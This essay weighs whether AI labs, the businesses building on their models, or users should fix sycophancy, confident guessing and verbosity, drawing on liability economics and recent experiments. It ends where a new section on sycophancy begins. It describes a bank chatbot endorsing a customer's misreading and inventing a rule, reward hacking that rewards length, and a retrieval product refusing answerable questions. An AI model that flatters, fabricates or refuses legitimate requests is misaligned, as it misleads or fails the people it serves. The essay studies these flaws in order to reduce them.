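# Who Should Fix Known Flaws in AI Models: Developers, Deployers or Users

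## Three known flaws and the parties who could reduce them

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. A handful of companies train them and sell access to other businesses, which build them into search tools, tutoring apps and customer-service chatbots. The developers release these models with flaws they have already measured or acknowledged. Three of the most common are tending to agree with the user, stating guesses as facts, and giving longer answers than the question needs. People disagree about whether these flaws should be reduced by the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, or the person who reads the answers.

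In an invented example, a bank charges £10 a month for an account but waives the fee if the balance stays at £1,000 or more all month. The bank's software team built its website's help chatbot on a model rented from an AI lab. A customer who has misread the rule tells the chatbot that they will avoid this month's fee by having £1,000 in the account on the last day. The chatbot replies that the customer has understood the rule perfectly. It adds that the bank checks balances at midnight on the last day, which is untrue and appears in none of the bank's documents. It then writes four paragraphs on budgeting, savings accounts and balance alerts, when a one-sentence correction would have been enough. The customer spends the money mid-month, tops up the account on the last day and is charged the £10.

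### What the flaws are and where they come from

The agreement in that reply is sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as a tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. They measure it as the average rate at which a model endorses the user's stance across prompts where the stance is false. Other writers also use the word for excessive praise and emotional validation where nobody has a fact wrong. The narrower definition is useful because it excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. To check for such a mistake, the bank can ask its chatbot when the fee is waived, without mentioning the customer's theory. If the chatbot gives the right rule, the customer's belief caused the error. If it gives the same wrong rule, the model never had the right one, and training it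 to agree less would not help.

The midnight check is a confident guess, which most of the literature calls a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, points out that a model may hedge on a true claim and assert a false one. Readers therefore cannot judge from the tone how well supported an answer is. Researchers call a model *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

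*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures verbosity against the "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", that is "Jupiter". A model's score on a question is the number of characters it writes beyond that length. The extra text takes the customer time to read and costs the bank money, since labs typically charge by the token, a fragment of text. Verbosity can also be a symptom of uncertainty. The paper cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that wordy answers tend to go with signs of uncertainty in the model and are often less accurate.

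Developers train these models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone produces false statements, even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof treats any language model as a classifier that counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which this classifier gets sentences wrong. The classifier does well on spelling, which has patterns, so misspellings are rare. But birthdays have no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts wrong answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that there is no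 statistical reason a model must make errors on facts that the text repeats, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic. A fee rule that one bank printed on one web page is much more like a birthday, so it is prone to the same errors.

A pretrained model's answers contain a usable signal of its uncertainty. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, that confidence matched accuracy well in pretrained models that answered directly. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which turns the raw model into an assistant, broke the match, as did step-by-step reasoning. Most tests make the problem worse by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer,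 which rewards guessing.

Sycophancy owes more to the second stage, post-training, and in particular to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer then trains the assistant to score highly with it. Shapira and colleagues trace how a bias travels along this path. If raters lean towards answers that endorse the user's view, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the last step amplifies the lean. For a given prompt, they show that the agreement rate changes by

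p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the chance that the model agreed before this training, m₁ and m₀ are averages of an exponential of the reward for agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is a scaling term. The sign depends on which kind of answer the reward favours. The size depends partly on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is evenly torn and about 0.02 when it agrees only 2% of the time. A model that is sure of its ground barely moves. An obscure fee rule is thus a bad case twice over, since a fact that is rare in the training text invites a guess and also leaves the model open to the customer's suggestion.

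Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The labs' private reward models may differ, but the result suggests that preference training doesn't always teach sycophancy.

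Excess length arises in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that raters find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings to chat models, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). Greater ability does not seem to require the extra words. When Borisov and colleagues gave 304 simple prompts to 76 models, the most concise was GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, which scored about 23 on an index of surplus characters. The far more capable GPT-5.2 scored about 87.

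In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that users get what they ask for. They rewrote answers to be longer or more flattering, changing as little else as they could, and compared people's choices with those of models that stand in for people in training and testing. People split about evenly on flattery, and reward models roughly matched them, but commercial chat models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time. Across five such features, including padding, jargon and vagueness, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The human data cover only 100 comparisons per feature, but the results suggest that training, which the developer runs, magnifies a modest lean in the data into something people did not want.

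### Who can change what, and who can see what

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor in the supply chain, including cloud companies, data suppliers and app stores. Four roles matter most for these flaws. The *developer* trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *integrator* builds a product on the model, using either an API (a connection to the developer's servers) or downloaded weights. The *deployer* provides the finished product to people, and the *end user* reads and acts on the answers.

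| Role | In the example | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The lab | Weights, default behaviour, timing of updates | Its own test results; aggregate logs, where its terms allow |
| Integrator | The bank's software team | System prompt (standing instructions to the model), retrieved documents, interface, sometimes fine-tuning | The product's logs and tests; whatever the lab publishes |
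| Deployer | The bank | Where to use the chatbot, human review, complaints procedure | The context of use, the true fee rule, complaints |
| End user | The customer | The wording of the question, whether to check the answer | Own circumstances; the answer on the screen |

The bank has several ways to limit these flaws. Its team can give the model the fee schedule with every question, which supplies the fact the model didn't retain from pretraining. It can instruct the model to correct mistaken customers and to stop after two sentences. It can send fee disputes to a member of staff. None of this changes the tendencies in the model's weights, and a bank that rents its model through an API usually cannot inspect those weights. An integrator that retrains a model may also cause new problems without realizing it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless data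 weakened a model's safeguards.

The lab, for its part, has no idea what the bank charges. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the general pattern. Developers know their models' limitations but not the uses; the firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work closest to where harm occurs; and the professional user, such as a bank, understands the use best while possibly knowing nothing of faults found further up. No one sees the whole. (Reed and colleagues call the adapting firm the "deployer", a word that means the bank here.)

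Companies that deploy AI systems may be less aware of their risks than the companies that supply them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Companies that had supplied the AI system had already disclosed that type of risk before 58% of the incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed someone else's system. This gap is suggestive at best, because filings show what a firm chose to tell investors rather than what it knew, and five large companies account for 76% of the incidents. Deployers are also at a disadvantage because, as Allmendinger and colleagues mention, a supplier can change a model's behaviour without notifying the businesses that rely on it, so the bank may test its chatbot in March and be running a different one in April.

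The developer can reach the most users, because one change to the weights carries over to every product that uses the new version, whereas a thousand integrators would each have to write their own system prompt. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument about prohibited content and leaked training data, which it considers more reliable to control in the model than through overlapping safeguards downstream. The argument seems to apply to flattery and padding too, since they arise in training that only the developer conducts. It is weaker for the fee rule itself, which the bank can change whenever it decides to. The paper also warns that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control. The customer in the example could have read the fee schedule, but the bank installed the chatbot so that customers would not have to.

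One company often holds several of these roles. A lab that runs its own chatbot is developer, integrator and deployer, so it can share the work only with the end user. The bank is integrator and deployer, but if it had bought the chatbot from a software vendor, the two firms would split those roles. If the bank retrained an open-weight model, it would also take on part of the developer's role. The law has its own definitions of these roles, so a firm's legal role may differ from its practical one.

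### Fixing, telling and paying

Responsibility for the chatbot's answer includes three duties that can fall on different parties. The duty to fix means making the flaw rarer or less damaging, by retraining the model or working around it. The duty to tell means passing on what one knows to someone who can use it. The duty to pay means bearing the loss when the flaw does harm.

In the example, the lab might be best able to make the model less agreeable. It might also owe the bank a figure for how often the model endorses a customer's false belief. The bank might owe the customer the £10, whether or not it could have prevented the error, and then try to recover the money from the lab. These duties are compatible, but confusion starts when fulfilling one is mistaken for fulfilling another. A notice under the chat window that "answers may contain mistakes" warns the customer but does not correct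 the flaw or identify which answer is wrong. A refund compensates one customer for an error but does not prevent the model from repeating it with the next.

Chaturvedi and colleagues find similar confusion in the research literature, where writers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency or liability. They call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". The duties do affect one another. A bank that must pay for a flaw has a reason to fix it, and a bank can hardly work around a flaw that nobody has told it about.

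### When a flaw counts as known

A known flaw here means a recurring fault, rather than a single wrong answer about a fee, that the developer has measured or acknowledged before or during release. Developers may know about a flaw in more or less detail. A lab may know from published research that preference training can encourage flattery, without knowing how often its newest model flatters. Or it may know the rate on a test set but not how the model behaves when bank customers ask about fees.

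Most proof that a company knew about a flaw would be in its own files. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions by three former US consumer-protection officials, covers pre-release tests, counts of user complaints, and reports by red teamers, who probe a model for faults. It also asks whether the company ran A/B tests, showing different users more and less sycophantic versions to compare growth, retention or paid conversions. A company with such results would know about the flaw and how it benefited from it. Complaints can also reveal a flaw after release, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

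If a flaw counts as known only once it has been measured, a developer can keep it "unknown" by not measuring it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers gave results on dozens of tests for all nine but did not report calibration for any, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had documented how RLHF affected it. The labs may have unpublished figures. For questions with short, checkable answers, measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most existing tests already supply both, so difficulty is a poor excuse for not reporting it. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form replies because researchers have not settled what counts as the answer or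 as the confidence in it.

One party may also know of a flaw that another does not. If forty customers complain that the chatbot misled them about the monthly fee, the bank knows of a recurring flaw that the lab may never have seen. The lab will learn of it only if the bank reports it or the complaints show up in logs that the lab is allowed to read.

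## What economic and moral theory says about who should act

When a lab and a bank both know of a flaw and either could reduce it, economists compare what each fix would cost with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand set out a famous version of this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew retied the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge in New York harbour, while the owner's attendant was not aboard. The barge broke loose and sank. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident times the loss, or B < PL.

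Suppose 20,000 customers a year ask the bank's chatbot about the monthly fee, and wrong answers lead 2% of them to incur a £10 charge, for a total loss of £4,000 a year. If supplying the fee schedule with every question costs £1,500 a year and prevents three-quarters of those errors, it prevents £3,000 of losses, and the bank would be careless not to do it.

Under the Hand test, a court examines one party's precaution at a time, so the bank could fail the test even if the lab could have prevented the same errors for a tenth of the price. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore looked for the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts leave the cost-benefit analysis to the parties and place the loss on whichever party was better able to do the analysis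 and act on it. That party would then have a reason to look for fixes that no judge had thought of.

Sharkey (2024) proposes applying product liability to AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, courts would ask whether the user or the developer was better placed to prevent the harm, so they would not have to trace how the model produced a particular output. It may still be hard to tell which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's objection that courts cannot achieve efficiency because technology changes and social cost has no objective measure. The objection has some force here, since one model update can change which party has the cheapest fix. But a rough estimate is enough when one party's fix is many times cheaper than another's.

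### When several parties can take care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that placing the whole loss on one party weakens the incentive for others to help prevent it. If the bank had to refund every mistaken fee, whatever the customer did, the customer would have no reason to check the fee schedule. One remedy is to refuse compensation to careless victims. Another is a negligence rule, under which the bank pays only if it took too little care. The bank then takes care to avoid paying, and the customer takes care because they bear the loss if the bank was careful. Both remedies depend on courts setting the right standard of care. The negligence rule also gives the bank too little reason to limit how widely it uses the chatbot, because a careful bank does not pay for the errors that remain.

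*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the argument to AI supply chains, arguing that any capable party will under-invest if a rule doesn't expose it to the loss. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error is not. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, would divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident.

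Even if several parties can act, it doesn't follow that they all should. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, distinguish joint care, where one party's precaution makes the other's more useful, from alternative care, where it makes the other's less useful. In the extreme case of alternative care, a second precaution is wasted. For example, if two bystanders on opposite banks of a river see someone drowning, only one needs to jump in.

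### One lab, 5,000 integrators and ten million users

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab rents its model to 5,000 integrators, each with 2,000 users. Sycophancy causes £1,000 of harm a year at each of 4,900 ordinary integrators, and £50,000 at each of the other 100, which deal with money or health. The lab can retrain the model for £2 million a year, which removes 60% of the harm at every integrator. An integrator can write and test its own safeguards for £1,000 a year, which halves the remaining harm in its product. A user can check answers, which takes time worth 50p a year and halves that user's remaining harm.

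| Who acts on sycophancy | Cost of fixes | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £9.90m | £9.90m |
| All 5,000 integrators | £5.00m | £4.95m | £9.95m |
| Only the 100 high-stakes integrators | £0.10m | £7.40m | £7.50m |
| Only the lab | £2.00m | £3.96m | £5.96m |
| Lab and all integrators | £7.00m | £1.98m | £8.98m |
| Lab and the 100 | £2.10m | £2.96m | £5.06m |
| Lab, the 100 and their users | £2.20m | £2.46m | £4.66m |

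Asking every integrator to act is slightly worse than doing nothing. For an ordinary integrator, the lab should act alone, because retraining leaves only £400 of harm there and spending another £1,000 would prevent just £200 of it. A bank or clinic still has £20,000 of harm left after retraining, so its own safeguards are well worth adding. Its users' checks are worth adding too, although it is generous to assume that they halve the harm, since users have little reason to check a mistaken belief that the chatbot has just confirmed.

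The result depends heavily on the lab's scale. If the 100 high-stakes integrators act, retraining prevents another £4.44 million of harm, so it is worthwhile at any price below that. A lab with 50 customers in the same proportions would prevent about £44,000 of harm by retraining, so it should not spend £2 million on it.

Verbosity is a different case because integrators want different amounts of text. Suppose that surplus text costs 4,000 integrators and their readers £2 million a year, or £500 per integrator, while another 1,000 integrators run tutoring and research tools that need long answers. Each of the 4,000 can remove 60% of its surplus by adding a line to its system prompt for £50. These fixes would cost £200,000 in total and leave £800,000 of harm a year. The lab could achieve the same reduction by shortening the default for everyone at a cost of £500,000, but the other 1,000 integrators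 would then have to spend £50 each to restore the longer answers. The total would be £550,000, which is £350,000 more than if the 4,000 integrators made the change themselves.

If the lab could spend £300,000 on making the model follow length instructions better, each integrator's line would remove 90% of the surplus instead of 60%, saving a further £600,000. This is joint care, because the lab's work makes the integrator's line more valuable. The sycophancy fixes, by contrast, were alternatives, because retraining cut the benefit of an ordinary integrator's safeguards from £500 to £200.

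So the lab's main job is to set a good default for sycophancy and to provide a good control for verbosity. One sycophancy setting suits nearly every business, since hardly any wants its chatbot to confirm a customer's misreading of a fee rule. Confident guessing needs work by both the lab and the bank, because the bank's fee schedule helps less if the lab has trained the model to guess rather than consult it. Experiments must measure how much real fixes achieve, and different percentages could change any of these answers.

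### Why bargaining may not correct a bad allocation

Ronald Coase's theorem suggests that it may not matter whom the law makes responsible. A forum post, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, gives the example of a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, the railway would pay the farmer to plant it if it were liable for the fires, and the farmer would plant it anyway if he bore the loss himself. Likewise, if integrators bore all the harm from sycophancy, they would gain £5.94 million from retraining that costs the lab £2 million, so they would profit even if they paid for it.

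One obstacle is that each of the 5,000 firms would get the better model whether or not it had contributed. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of one lab and several competing businesses. The lab's return on safety work grows with the number of businesses it serves, but the lab may still do too little of it. The businesses would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, and the fees add up to less than that joint amount.

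Buyers also need to know a product's risks. Shavell notes that if customers understood these risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky products, and firms would make their products safe even without liability. An integrator that cannot find out how often a model flatters cannot demand a discount for it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study a different gap in knowledge, in which neither party knows whose precautions are cheaper, so neither can predict whom a court will blame. A precaution by either party reduces the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to leave it to the other, and both do too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines for omitting a precaution avoid this problem, because the fines apply even if no accident happens, but their result assumes an ideal regulator.

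Lawsuits give companies little incentive to prevent small losses, because few people would sue a bank over £10. Shavell points out that a harm can go unchallenged for this reason even if a precaution costing a hundredth as much would have prevented it. In theory, higher damages can make up for the missing claims. If only one misled customer in 50 gets the money back, the bank pays an average of 20p for each £10 of harm, so damages of £500 per successful claim would restore its incentive to prevent the harm. Carelessness is also hard to prove because, as Williams and colleagues note, claimants know much less than developers about how the models work. Many of these losses are also purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend negligence law to such injuries where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious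 human wrongdoing.

Contracts could in principle assign each fix to the right party, but a small integrator usually has to accept the lab's standard terms. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports that participants from industry, government and universities in Singapore worried about "take it or leave it" terms in a market with few developers, who differ little in how responsibly they act. Banks, however, had begun to negotiate specific terms with developers because the law holds banks directly liable for failures. This is some evidence that liability placed on deployers can reach developers through contracts, at least when the customer is large.

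Liability is a weaker incentive for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, which economists call the *judgment-proof problem*. For example, a tutoring start-up might have £20,000 in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm. A £5,000 safeguard that halved that chance would prevent £10,000 of expected harm. But because the start-up can lose no more than £20,000, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only £200. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows more generally that a deployer that bears only part of the loss from its AI's errors will check the AI's work too little. Shavell lists several possible responses, including minimum assets for firms in risky activities, safety regulation, and liability for a party with some control over the insolvent one. In an AI supply chain, that party could be the lab.

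Compulsory insurance might also help, but only if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the insured firm has less reason to be careful.

### Regulating the lab, the integrator or both

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety instead of waiting for harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how the effects of such a requirement depend on which firm must meet it. One firm develops a general-purpose model and the other, a specialist, adapts it, much like the lab and the integrator here. The regulator first announces a minimum for one or both firms, which then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to some level of safety. The specialist then either raises that level further or abandons the deal, in which case neither firm earns anything.

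In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires 0.49 from the specialist alone. The developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because a profit of 0.0049 is better than none, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245. The rule has therefore reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

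That is a small drop, but the same formulas show that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter in the worst case. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that reduces safety, unless one firm takes all the revenue. Rules on both firms can do much better. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked this outcome without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

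How far this applies to known flaws depends on several assumptions. In the game, safety is a single number that either firm can raise, so the specialist can always make up for a developer that does too little. A bank that rents its model through an API may be unable to do that for sycophancy, because the flaw comes from weights the bank cannot change. The game also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that customers pay more for a safer product. The last assumption is doubtful for sycophancy, since people in the experiment by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues split about evenly over flattering answers. A lab whose customers enjoy flattery may have less reason to fix sycophancy than the game implies.

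In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard imposed on the businesses never backfires by reducing the lab's investment. The model includes competition between businesses and bargaining over access fees after the lab has invested, and it assumes that errors decline with the amount of safety training data. The standard probably doesn't backfire because businesses that have to meet it will pay more for a model that already partly does. Making the lab liable for accidents changes little in this model. The way the lab charges has more effect, and it invests more under subscriptions than under per-token charges. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat backfiring as inevitable. But both models give reasons to want some pressure on the lab, because in one the lab shifts work onto the specialist, and in the other it receives too little of the benefit it creates.

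Competition policy can also affect who fixes a flaw by changing what the fix costs. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), policies that intensify price competition among downstream firms lead the lab to charge less for fine-tuning, which encourages those firms to improve their products. Policies that intensify quality competition lead the lab to charge more, and quality falls.

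### Four principles that can conflict

Lawyers tend to consider fairness as well as cost. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties. *Control* gives a party more responsibility the more it determines how the AI is designed or used. *Foreseeability* assigns duties to whoever can reasonably anticipate the harm. *Benefit* requires those who profit from the AI to bear a matching share of the burden, and *capability* considers each party's expertise, resources and technical access. Teichmann argues that the four principles together prevent parties from being given impossible duties or avoiding responsibility by blaming others.

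By these criteria, the lab is fairly clearly responsible for sycophancy in a model it rents out through an API, because it controls the training, can foresee the flaw, earns the fees and has the researchers. In other cases, different parties meet different criteria. A small firm that downloads a model's weights has control, because it is free to retrain them, but it may lack the staff and computers to do so. The lab that gave the weights away has the capability but no longer controls the copy. Teichmann accepts that a developer's duties should relax once it releases the weights, since it can't govern later use. That makes sense for a fee rule, but less sense for flattery, which the lab trained into the model while it still had full control.

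The party that benefits from a flaw may not be the only one that can fix it. When a model pads its answers, a lab that charges by the token earns more, but the integrator can shorten them with a line of instructions. Control and foreseeability can also lie with different parties. When a model guesses confidently about a bank's fees, the lab decides how readily the model guesses, but the bank knows which rule customers misread. Basing the duty to act on foreseeability gives the lab another reason not to measure its model's flaws.

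For borderline cases, Teichmann suggests asking who has control over the relevant aspect of the model and the capability to address it. This is sensible, and close to looking for the cheapest cost avoider, but it leaves out the other two principles, foreseeability and benefit, in the cases where they would give a different answer. The four principles may be more useful for assigning different duties. Control and capability are good reasons to make a party fix a flaw, foreseeability is a reason to make it tell others, and benefit is a reason to make it pay. The lab that profits from padding might then owe its customers a refund even if the easiest fix is a line in their system prompts.

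### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Suppose the customer in the bank example wants to know whom to blame. The raters who preferred agreeable answers made thousands of small choices. An engineer at the lab approved the update, the bank's software team wrote a short system prompt, and a manager signed off on the launch. Perhaps none of them did anything that would seem blameworthy alone. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a harm that no individual seems responsible for it.

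A *responsibility gap* can arise even when only one party is involved. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Matthias to chatbots. Designers cannot fully predict what a learning system will do, so it is hard to hold them fully responsible for a particular outcome, and there may be nobody else to hold responsible either. Reed and colleagues cite a related view that a party is properly accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In their account of the supply chain, one party often has the knowledge and another has the control.

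The argument is weaker for known flaws. A lab that has measured its model endorsing false beliefs in 5% of tests can be confident that the model will mislead some customers, even if it cannot predict which ones. The lab chose to release the model with that error rate, and it can answer for that choice without having foreseen the particular conversation about a bank fee. A gap in responsibility may remain for behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed.

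The reply to the problem of many hands is that blame need not shrink as more people share it. If both bystanders at the river just watch, neither is excused by the other's presence, even though only one needed to jump in. Reed and colleagues apply similar reasoning to regulation. They would hold developers and integrators accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while leaving the regulated firm, such as the bank, primarily responsible.

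Compensation is different, because the customer lost £10 only once and the lab and the bank have to divide that sum. People may also *feel* less responsible in a group, whatever philosophers conclude. Participants in Norhashim's roundtable thought that users already feel less responsible because they are distant from the workings of AI. A lab and a bank that agree they are both responsible for flattery may each wait for the other to act, unless someone has decided which will retrain the model and which will test it on questions about fees.

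## Experiments on fixes by the developer and by the integrator

How a lab and a bank should divide the work depends on how much each one's fixes achieve. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the bank's fixes, which leave the model unchanged, work better than one might expect. But these fixes have side effects, and the same fix can work well on one lab's model and badly on another's.

### Why tests reward guessing

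Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" even when p is 0.05. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives a little. Labs use such scores to choose their data and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

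Kalai and colleagues propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test demands. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the charge is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 70% chance it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the charge at 0.75 as 2 points, which is a slip.) The test would also state the charge in the question, because a sensible model should guess more freely in a pub quiz than about a drug dose.

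*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives an example of how scoring only on accuracy can favor a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

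A lab can also put the penalty into training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states its confidence with each answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the gap between that number and its confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04. The model maximises its average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also trains models with a scoring rule of this kind instead of a right-or-wrong reward.

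This method would divide the work sensibly. The lab would train the model to report its confidence, and each integrator would choose the level below which its product says "I don't know". A quiz app might set that level at 40% and a bank at 95%. The bank's threshold would be of little use unless the lab had made the model's reported confidence reliable.

### What integrators can do about guessing

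The integrator's most effective fix for guessing is to supply the facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the integrator's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products, and GPT-5.4 without any documents, on 1,000 factual questions, asking each question three times. GPT-5.4 alone was wrong about 56% of the time, and the RAG products were wrong 2 to 3% of the time. OpenAI's RAG product also ran on GPT-5.4, so retrieval accounts for its improvement.

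OpenAI's and Google's products both received the same instruction to rely on the documents, which included wording for declining to answer. On 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, OpenAI's product still answered in 12 of 54 trials, and Google's answered in 53. Google's answers were right 33 times, because the underlying model had learned those facts in training. A bank couldn't rely on this, since the model probably never learned its fee rules. A model with this habit would fill a gap in the bank's documents with something like the midnight balance check.

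Eighteen questions is a small sample, but the difference between 22% and 98% is far too large to be chance. An integrator can't assume that an instruction to decline will work just because it worked on another model. The bank can easily test this by asking its chatbot about a fee that does not exist.

The third product came from CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own company. It never received the instruction to decline, because its platform does not accept instructions with each request, yet it answered only 9 of the 54 trials. It also declined 11% of all questions, even though the documents contained answers to 98% of them. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals after it had already retrieved the answer. A bank that wants fewer invented answers may have to accept some unnecessary refusals and pay staff to help the customers whose questions were declined.

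Even with retrieval, the lab still contributes to the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

An integrator can also tell the model the penalty for an error. In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors. GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But when the stated penalty was three points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The instruction made the models more cautious but not cautious enough, a fault in their confidence that an integrator is poorly placed to correct.

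Checking answers worked better. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its answers agreed. If they disagreed, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
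| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. It takes three calls to the model instead of one, which a bank might accept for questions about money. A lab competing on accuracy has less reason to build the check in, because it lowered the accuracy of all four models.

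Chaturvedi and colleagues explain which checks an integrator can run through a closed API. One is the sampling method that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues used to measure confidence. If ten answers to the same question split 7–2–1 by meaning, the disagreement is a warning sign. But the method misses an error that the model repeats every time. If the chatbot always wrongly says that the bank checks balances at midnight, all ten answers will agree. The bank would catch that error by comparing each claim in the answer with its fee schedule, provided the schedule is complete and up to date. Usually only the lab can run checks that use the model's internal activity.

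### Sycophancy: retraining the model

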